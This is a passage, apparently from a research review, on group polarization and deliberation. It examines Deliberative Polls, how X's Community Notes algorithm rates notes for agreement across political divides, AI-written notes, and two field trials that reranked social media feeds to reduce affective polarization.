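Discussion can also make people more extreme, an effect the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes how a group that leans one way before a discussion tends to lean further that way afterwards. Most of the arguments its members hear support the side they already favour, and they also adjust their views to fit in with the group.

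In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. People from mostly liberal Boulder talked to one another, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

Deliberative Polls mostly avoid this. Sunstein (2000) acknowledged that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and credited the setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which Fishkin co-wrote, examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls. It found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform, or to adopt the views of their socially advantaged members.

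Fishkin and colleagues also credit the confidential questionnaires, which relieve participants of pressure to go along with the group. But confidentiality can't be enough by itself. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous opinions became more extreme in Colorado. The mix of people and arguments probably matters more. A feed that removes posts by political opponents, as Milli and colleagues' simulated feed largely did, therefore moves its users closer to the Colorado arrangement, even if the remaining posts are polite.

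### Reconsidering or moving in parallel

Party averages can't show whether individuals reconsidered their views or everyone drifted the same way. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. After a discussion they rate it 4, 6 and 8, still in the same order. If they instead rated it 6, 4 and 8, the average and spread would be the same, but Ana would now rate it higher than Ben.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They measure it with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares every possible pair of participants:

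tau = share of pairs in the same order as before − share of pairs in reversed order

A lower tau means more mixing. In the example, tau is 1 when the order is unchanged. When Ana overtakes Ben, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

The researchers applied this to two large Deliberative Polls run on Stanford's platform with Meta, one on virtual worlds in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. Both polls randomly assigned people to discussion or a control group, which removes much of the doubt about the Dallas comparison. On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, tau was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group.

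The difference was consistent but small. The median tau in 2022 was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without, so about 38 in every 100 pairs swapped order with deliberation and 35 without it. In 2023 the figures were about 34 and 31. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens whenever people answer the same survey twice, and deliberation adds two or three swapped pairs per 100.

Mixing also does not prove that people weighed reasons. The measure ranks all participants together, although they talked in hundreds of separate rooms. If everyone conformed to the majority in their own room, and those majorities differed, the overall order would also change.

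A language model rated 6,232 statements from the transcripts of a third event, with 617 participants from US colleges, for whether they supported the proposal, offered examples or anecdotes, and said anything new. In rooms where people spoke more favourably of a proposal, participants moved further towards it, and those who had said nothing about it moved about three quarters as much. The link was stronger where speakers gave examples or anecdotes, while new arguments made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people respond to reasons, but an anecdote can be persuasive without being good evidence. Participants may also have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

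Disagreement, measured by the spread of answers, grew after deliberation on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, whereas in the control groups it almost always shrank. A system that rewards only convergence would score some of these discussions as failures.

### What a feed or chatbot could reproduce

Some of the conditions in Dallas are easy to build into software, and others depend on people having agreed to meet.

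| Condition | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Can select them from users' posts | Can supply them, but no committee checks each answer |
| Equal chance to speak | Can limit how much space one author gets | Can manage turns in a group, but not when it has only one user |
| Questions to rival experts | Can show experts' posts, but not arrange an exchange | Can answer questions, but as a single source |
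| Confidential judgment | Can hide users' likes from one another | Can keep the conversation private |
| Set agenda | Could offer a separate space for one topic | Can keep to a topic if the user agrees |
| Random sample | No, because users choose whether to post | No, because users choose whether to ask |
| Mutual presence | No | No, though it can describe or imitate opponents |
| Consent to take part | Only if users opt in | Only if users opt in |

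When deliberation moves to a feed or a chatbot, the most serious loss may be that opponents no longer meet. Fishkin and colleagues explain the warmer ratings by the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice, especially when their members have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional support. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans spent three days in the same small group, working out what to ask the experts. Someone who scrolls past an opponent's post shares no task with its author. A chatbot can explain the opponent's reasons well, but the user still hasn't met anyone who holds them.

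People went to Dallas knowing that they would hear from the other side. A platform could also ask for consent before changing what users see, but it would then mostly reach people who like the idea, and they may need it least. If it changes the default ranking instead, it exposes everyone to the change without asking. Setting an agenda is similarly difficult online, since most people open a feed without intending to settle any question.

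One advantage of a feed over a weekend in Dallas is that people use it every day. The participants' new attitudes faded as they returned to their usual social circles and media during a bitter campaign. A ranker could change part of that environment, though its effect on any one day would be much weaker than a long conversation's.

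## Community Notes: ranking by agreement across divides

Community Notes, the system on X that attaches short corrections and added context to posts, is probably the most widely used example of bridging. It decides whether everyone on X sees a note, based on whether people who usually disagree find the note helpful, but it doesn't rank a feed. Volunteers called contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X publishes the program's code, and releases the notes and ratings after 48 hours, so outside researchers know far more about this system than about most rankers.

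Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first the program recommended any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, a rule that one large or organized group could satisfy by itself. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that replaced this rule, and X still uses that model as the core of the system.

### From ratings to a verdict

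The model predicts how a given contributor will rate a given note, where 1 means "helpful", 0.5 "somewhat helpful" and 0 "not helpful":

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The first term, μ (mu), reflects how readily contributors call notes helpful. The rater intercept reflects how generous this contributor is compared with the others. The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint that runs from negative to positive. The model multiplies them, so it predicts a higher rating when both have the same sign and a lower one when their signs differ. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

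The program starts from a huge, mostly empty table of contributors' ratings of notes and adjusts all the terms until its predictions fit those ratings. It is given no information about what the scale means or how anyone votes. Contributors who repeatedly approve of the same notes end up near each other on the scale. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative positions correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it hardly improved the predictions.

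The program also penalizes large terms. In the published version, it minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Since the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on an equally large factor, the program explains as much as it can by viewpoint. A note gets a high intercept only if contributors with different viewpoints approve of it. X shows notes with an intercept of about 0.40 or more. Notes with a clearly negative intercept are labeled "not helpful", and those in between stay hidden as "needs more ratings".

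Suppose ten equally generous people (all with a rater intercept of 0) rate two notes, and μ is 0.4. Eight people have a factor of +1 and two have a factor of −1. All eight people with a factor of +1 approve of note one, and neither person with a factor of −1 does. Six people with a factor of +1 and both people with a factor of −1 approve of note two. Each note has 80% approval, so a rule that counted approvals would treat them alike.

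If we ignore the penalty, the best fit makes each group's predicted rating equal to its approval rate. With i for the note intercept and f for the note factor, note one gives:

0.4 + i + f = 1 (the eight)

0.4 + i − f = 0 (the two)

Adding the equations for note one gives 0.8 + 2i = 1, so i is 0.1. For note two, the right-hand sides are 0.75 and 1, so 0.8 + 2i = 1.75 and i is 0.475. Only note two clears the threshold.

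In this simple case the intercept is the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus μ. Group size doesn't matter, so the two people at −1 count as much as the eight at +1. To reach 0.40 the average has to be at least 80%, so neither group's approval can be below 60%. This is a little more lenient than ranking by the lower approval rate, because high approval in one group can make up for somewhat lower approval in the other.

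The real system is stricter. The penalty pulls every intercept towards zero. Li and Bakker point out that this pull is fixed, while the evidence against it grows with each rating. With the penalty included and all else equal, note two would fall short after ten ratings and would need more ratings in the same proportions. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

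### What a note does to a post

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter showed some randomly sampled users potentially misleading tweets alone and showed others the same tweets with notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

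In an earlier survey comparing ways of choosing notes, notes chosen by the new model cut agreement with the tweets by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the new model's choices more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. But the team used this survey to pick its algorithm, and the option that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is, so the 26% is more trustworthy than the 41%.

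Twitter then ran an experiment on the live platform, randomly showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. People who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This range measures only the effect on individual readers, not the further effect on people who would have seen the post through those readers' retweets.

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of notes on whole posts. The study tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, of which 6,753 ended up displaying one. It compared each of these 6,753 with a group of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that their combined history matched the post's own until its note was displayed. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the post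 and its comparison group after that point.

| Effect of a note on | After display | Over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because most of the sharing happens before the note arrives. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate, from work by Yuwei Chuai and others, of a 62% average fall in spread. These figures are evidence that notes reduce engagement with misleading posts, but the surveys matter more for deliberation because they recorded what people said they believed.

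### Why most notes stay hidden

X had rated only 9.4% of the notes written since the start of 2024 as helpful and left 87.1% waiting for more ratings, according to data from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), later updated to June 2026. The helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024. Notes that get a verdict wait a median of about six hours for it, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an analysis of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

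One reason is a shortage of raters. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. The other 46% have enough ratings but still no verdict. Some of these are mediocre, and others have one-sided support. R Street Institute explains that the program holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most raters approve. This affects political notes more than the average note, and perhaps more than any other kind. X showed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes.

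When raters split along the usual lines, readers see no note, whereas a Deliberative Poll would show them both sides' arguments. Contributors do argue with one another out of ordinary users' sight, partly by writing notes that say a post needs no note. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research that describes this as a venue for debate in its own right.

### Whether the agreement lasts

X keeps recalculating a note's score as ratings come in, so a displayed note can later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 437,396 notes from the public launch in late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, and less likely if it was about science or the economy.

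The researchers then compared ratings from the four hours before and after a note appeared. Displaying a note immediately raised the number of ratings by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Contributors who had usually rated notes the way the note's author did became more favourable to the note, while those who had usually rated them the opposite way became more negative. The second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without those ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than the scores of notes that had lasted.

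Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating, and much less because of poor quality. That may be right, but the rerun is weak evidence for it, because an algorithm that measures agreement between opponents will naturally find more of it once the opponents' ratings are removed. Alternatively, X may have displayed the notes too early, after a small group happened to agree, and displaying them then drew ratings from the people whose agreement the system was supposed to require. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate honest disagreement from bias or coordination. Under either explanation, nearly a third of the notes that X displayed as having agreement across divides later lost that status.

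### Raters who conform and raters who coordinate

The model relies on ratings reflecting what contributors think. In September 2022 Twitter gave contributors a reason to rate differently by making the right to write notes depend on how often their ratings matched the final verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between shared viewpoint and approval fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes after the change.

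The researchers see this as conformity: people in the minority learned to predict the verdict and vote for it. The pattern is suggestive, but Twitter was also changing owners and admitting many new contributors that autumn, and each person's position on the scale depends on who else is rating. The link between viewpoint and approval would also weaken if people were learning to judge notes on their merits, which would be a welcome result. Conformity is still a serious concern, since Deliberative Polls use confidential questionnaires specifically to avoid rewarding it.

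Groups who want a particular note to pass pose a more deliberate threat. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found in simulations on X's historical data that a coordinated group could sometimes pose as people who disagree and so fake the agreement the algorithm requires. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have lifted up to 10.7% over the threshold. For notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful", the figure was zero. They also found a flaw that, in unusual cases, lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score.

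These figures cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Because of the study, it added another safeguard that recalculates each score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X withholds the note. Outsiders can choose which notes to rate, but they have much less control over which ones X asks them about. Some other defences, such as requiring more ratings, would add further delay to a system that is already slow.

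### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI programs that write notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and human contributors still decide which ones appear. An early count by the Tow Center, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found eight AI accounts writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues, who belong to X's Community Notes team, report that by June a single program their team built and runs, the Community Writer, was writing 52% of the notes shown.

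The R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the AI programs work from lists of posts on which users have already requested a note, and X limits how many notes the programs can submit if their notes do badly.

Li and Bakker built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes (13% against 18%), apparently largely because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the researchers recalculated the scores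 from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced.

It is harder to establish whether the programs add to human work or replace it. R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, which suggests the programs add to human work. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But when the Community Writer and someone else both write on a post, the Community Writer writes first 60% of the time, so on some of the posts with only AI notes, a person might have written a good note if the AI had not written one first.

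A rough calculation suggests a bit of both. According to Miller and colleagues, the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, or from every 100 notes to 186. If the Community Writer still had its 52% share, all other writers, including other AI programs, supplied about 89 of the 186. AI therefore accounts for the growth, and people probably have somewhat fewer notes on display than before. This doesn't show that AI drove people away, since Indicator found that the community of contributors was already shrinking in 2025.

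Losing human writers would matter most where they are strongest. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which argued for mixing human and AI writers, lists these strengths as breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how people will take them. X has also tried combining the two in Collaborative Notes, which it introduced in February 2026. X's chatbot Grok drafts a note, then revises it with the help of contributors' ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

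The Community Writer is also a language model trained towards a bridging objective. Its makers tuned one of its two writing models on past notes and ratings to produce notes that contributors will find helpful, and other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to pass. The same method can make a chatbot flatter its users, but here approval has to come from both sides. This requirement may reduce coverage. X allows an AI writer 50 notes a day if its net success rate is 10% and 500 if the rate is 20%, so a developer who wants the larger allowance has a strong incentive to avoid posts that will split the raters.

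### Meta's version, and X's search for posts that opponents like

Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in January 2025 and soon began testing its own Community Notes, based on X's published algorithm. TikTok and Google have similar features, but Selvam and colleagues know of no other company that has disclosed how its version works.

The November 2026 midterms were the first US national election under Meta's new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had previously exempted from fact-checking, but many offered needless context or opinion. Meta publishes only a list of recent notes, without the ratings, so outsiders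 cannot check how those notes passed. Still, the notes offering needless context or opinion illustrate that such an algorithm selects for broad approval, which a note can win without correcting anything.

In June 2025 X tried to apply the idea beyond corrections, and Keith Coleman, the product executive in charge, told Axios that the effort had "potential to change the world". Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* reported that a small group of contributors would be prompted to rate ordinary posts that were attracting likes and to say why they liked them, for example because a post was funny or helped unify a polarized debate. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

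Asking for reasons was sensible, because likes alone can't show whether people valued a post's insight or just found it cute. But the pilot did not change anyone's feed. Social Media Today quoted X as saying that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might one day help to "spotlight" posts. The Express Tribune carried an update of 24 July 2025, in which X thanked the participants, and this appears to be the last public news of the pilot. X doesn't seem to have published any results, released the algorithm or announced that its feed uses the ratings. The pilot is therefore evidence that a large platform considered ranking by bridging, but not evidence about whether it would work.

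### Agreeing on a fact

A typical note makes a claim that anyone can check, such as where someone took a photograph. Two people who disagree about immigration can both accept that a picture shows a different country from the one claimed, without understanding each other's reasons. The shopkeeper who opposes closing her street to cars could learn from a note that most supporters of the plan are parents, not cyclists, but not how much lost trade a safer crossing is worth. Raters would presumably split over a note that offered an answer to that.

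True notes on factual questions can fail in the same way. Suppose that 95% of one side and 35% of the other approve of an accurate note about vaccines. By the simplified arithmetic above, its intercept is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, which is too low for X to show it. The model has no term for whether a note is true. Wojcik and colleagues warned from the start that in an extreme case the system might work well only on trivial topics, but said that in practice it was producing good notes on politics and health. A study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues gives some support for this, since medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But a study of this kind can't measure how many accurate notes never appeared, and the low success rate of political notes suggests that the number is not small.

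Even a successful correction may not resolve the broader disagreement. In Twitter's surveys, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's specific claim, but their ratings of the tweet's accuracy hardly changed. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

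## Two field trials that reranked social media feeds

The experiments on engagement ranking described earlier compared feeds that X, Facebook and Instagram could already produce, such as chronological ones. None of those feeds ranked posts by their content. Two teams of researchers have since tried this without the companies' help, by asking participants to install a browser extension. When a participant opens a feed, the extension intercepts the batch of posts sent by the platform and passes it to the researchers' server, where a program scores and reorders the posts before the participant sees any. The control group's posts also go through the server but come back unchanged, so both groups wait equally long. The extension works only in a desktop browser, so it can't change what people see on their phones.

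### Moving hostile posts up and down X's feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) described a ten-day trial on X during the US election campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The trial targeted political posts that expressed any of eight things: animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, distrust of other people, a wish to keep away from the other party's supporters, and biased judgments of politicized facts.

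A language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each post expressed, and the extension moved posts that expressed at least four. A post that only calls the other party's supporters traitors would count once, for animosity, and stay where it was. If its author added that nobody should befriend them, that no senator should make a deal with them and that the president should ignore any judge who sides with them, the count would reach four. The high threshold matters because some of the attitudes can be reasonable, such as opposing a bipartisan deal because its terms are bad.

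The approach comes from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), in which Chenyan Jia and colleagues turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a ranking objective. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the resulting classifier agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. It had also reduced partisan animosity in a laboratory study where people read a fixed feed. The trial on X tested whether it would do the same in people's own feeds.

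The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. About 11% of what they saw at the start met the four-category standard for hostile posts. The researchers left the feeds unaltered for three days. For the next week, they moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, so that this group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. In other participants' feeds, they inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from the feeds of others in the study, so that this group saw 23% more than its own control group.

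The effects below are differences from the control groups, all on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers found no effect on feeling calm or excited. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant by the day after the trial.

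Each change in warmth is uncertain by itself. For participants who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for the final survey is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. But two separately randomized comparisons moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is reassuring. These comparisons are much better evidence that hostile posts affect readers than the audit by Milli and colleagues, which recorded what people felt about tweets that Twitter had chosen for them. Participants are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% reported no effect on their experience of X.

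A 91% cut in hostile posts and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size, which is odd because the cut should have had a much larger effect if every hostile post did equal harm. Perhaps people who already see many such posts react strongly to a few new ones, or one of the estimates is far from the true value. The margins of error are wide enough that either is possible.

Jia told Northeastern University's news service, "We didn't remove anything", and said the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship. Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling. But exposure to those posts fell by 91%, so few participants did, and most didn't know there was anything to look for.

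The trial also doesn't show that participants understood their opponents better. They saw fewer of the angriest posts, which is different from hearing better reasons. Demoting hostile posts may correct a false impression if those posts had made the other party's supporters seem worse than they are, but the trial did not measure whether participants' impressions became more accurate.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers reported that reranking had no significant effect on visits to X, time spent there, likes or reposts. However, participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in their control group, a difference that would matter to a company if it were real. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that covered the published version, participants who saw fewer hostile posts did spend slightly less time on X and gave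 fewer likes. The early null result therefore doesn't show that a platform can reduce hostile posts without losing engagement.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the trial by Stray and colleagues, was much larger, with 9,386 participants. Its organizers held a competition for new rankers, chose three entries with the help of expert judges and added two rankers of their own. They tested the rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension from September 2024 to February 2025. About two in seven participants formed a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking, and the organizers randomly assigned the rest to one of the five rankers.

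The organizers' own two rankers reorder posts and comments without adding or removing any. They use classifiers that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained on people's ratings of about 12,000 online comments. One of them, Uprank Bridging, averages the scores for six traits: reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, personal stories and affinity (references to shared interests or outlooks). The organizers dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments.

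Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts penalties:

score = constructive traits − ½ × divisive traits − ½ × toxic traits

Each term is an average. The divisive traits are fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (portraying people as inferior or as outsiders). The toxic traits are general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse explains in detail why her hospital is unsafe and angrily blames its managers. Her post scores 0.5 for constructive traits, 0.6 for divisive ones and 0.2 for toxic ones. A polite thank-you note to a neighbour scores 0.4 for constructive traits and 0 for the others. Uprank Bridging ranks the nurse's post first, by 0.5 to 0.4. With the penalties, her post scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1 and falls below the thank-you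 note, even though only her post gives reasons.

Jigsaw calls the constructive traits "bridging", but they describe how a comment is written. In the stricter sense, bridging depends on whether opposed groups value the comment. Diverse Approval, one of the competition entries, comes closest to this. It replaces posts about political and social issues with others that both Democrats and Republicans should like. A language model scores each candidate post from 1 to 5 on how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat would find it, and again for an average Republican. Posts need at least 3 on both scores, and the ranker favours those whose lower score is highest. It also adds such posts to feeds with little political content, so that they make up at least 15% of the feed.

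Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts in a feed with posts that contradict expectations about the parties, such as a conservative supporting abortion rights or a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery. It selects some of these posts using each participant's answers to the first survey, looking for posts the participant disagrees with from sources they usually agree with, and posts they agree with from sources they usually don't.

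Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organizations consider reliable. Half of the posts it draws on come from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker picks the posts closest in topic to what the participant already sees, and the inserted posts make up no more than 15% of a day's posts.

### What happened to polarization

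Stray and colleagues found the largest falls in affective polarization with the rankers "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic". The table shows how each ranker's group differed from the control group. Effects on polarization and experiences are in standard deviations, and effects on time are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
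|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, which is disappointing for bridging. But its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of 0.024, so it may have worked as well as Add News. The organizers acknowledge that the trial was too small to tell the rankers apart. Diverse Approval is also a weak test of bridging, because it relied on a language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would like, which the researchers did not systematically check. On Community Notes, by contrast, the approval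 comes from real people who have a record of disagreeing.

Penalizing toxic posts seems to help. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had nearly three times the estimated effect of Uprank Bridging, though chance could explain the difference. The trial by Piccardi and colleagues also found an effect from demoting hostile posts. The two results suggest that showing people less outrage reduces dislike more than showing them more courtesy does. But demoting posts can't be the only way to reduce dislike, since Add News did so without demoting any.

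The average fall of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers had two parts. People warmed towards the other party by 0.025 standard deviations and cooled towards their own by 0.028, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. About half of the improvement therefore appears to have come from people liking their own side less, but in Dallas nearly all of it came from liking the other side more. Cooling towards one's own party may be healthy for someone who was too devoted to it, but it doesn't make that person like political opponents more.

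The fall of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap is less certain than the fall in the index. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a rise of about 0.1, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average gap was 40 degrees, so most of it remained. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found in the trial on X, but the 2.1 is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The published data from that trial include ratings of participants' own party only from before the feeds changed, so readers cannot use them to calculate how the gap changed.

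### Outcomes that did not change

The researchers named ten primary outcomes in advance. They found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, news knowledge, well-being, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it.

The empathy result matters most for deliberation, because one of the two empathy questions asked whether people find it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. The average effect was 0.012 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.055. This rules out a large gain in empathy, but not a gain as big as the fall in polarization.

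Some rankers also missed their more specific aims. Add News was designed to increase knowledge, but its users did no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about the other party, yet its users rated their opponents as slightly more supportive of violence, a difference that chance could explain. But people who used any of the five rankers became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

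Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If the rankers had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, at least one would still appear significant about 40% of the time. A strict correction would lower the threshold for each result from 5% to 0.5%. The reported margins of error imply about a 2% chance of seeing a fall in polarization this large if the rankers had no effect, so that result would not meet the stricter threshold. The correction may be too strict here, because four of the five rankers were built specifically to reduce polarization, and a separate trial on X found a change in the same direction.

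The estimates for all five rankers were negative, which Stray and colleagues also find encouraging. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all five groups with the same control group. If the control group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranker would look better.

### Who stayed in the trial

Recruiting and keeping participants was hard. More than 250,000 people began a screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but many removed it within days. The main sample is the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 people, 22% of those who installed the extension, completed the final survey. The researchers had hoped for as many as 12,000.

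Dropout would have biased the results if a ranker had driven particular people away, but the researchers found no sign of that. About 53% of the control group completed at least one of the two later surveys, as did nearly the same share of people with altered feeds. Participants' backgrounds predicted completion equally well in both groups. Comparisons between the groups are therefore probably fair, but they describe people willing to keep a researcher's extension in their browser for months, who may tolerate an altered feed better than most.

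The six-month figure is how long the extension ran, but the final survey took place in January 2025, only three to four months after most of the changes began. On Facebook, Diverse Approval, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News started on 21 October, two weeks before the election. People who answered only the pre-election survey had therefore used some of the altered feeds for a few weeks.

The altered feeds were also a small part of the social media participants saw. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, while half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of that time must have been on phones or other platforms, where the rankers didn't change what they saw.

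### What the rankers cost

The trial's paper describes a way to reduce polarization "without sacrificing engagement". According to its abstract, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

These averages appear to cover only two of the five rankers, "Uprank Bridging" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic". They almost exactly match the combined figures for those two. This may be because the time calculation starts the control group's comparison period on the date those two rankers began. A simple average of all five rankers gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X.

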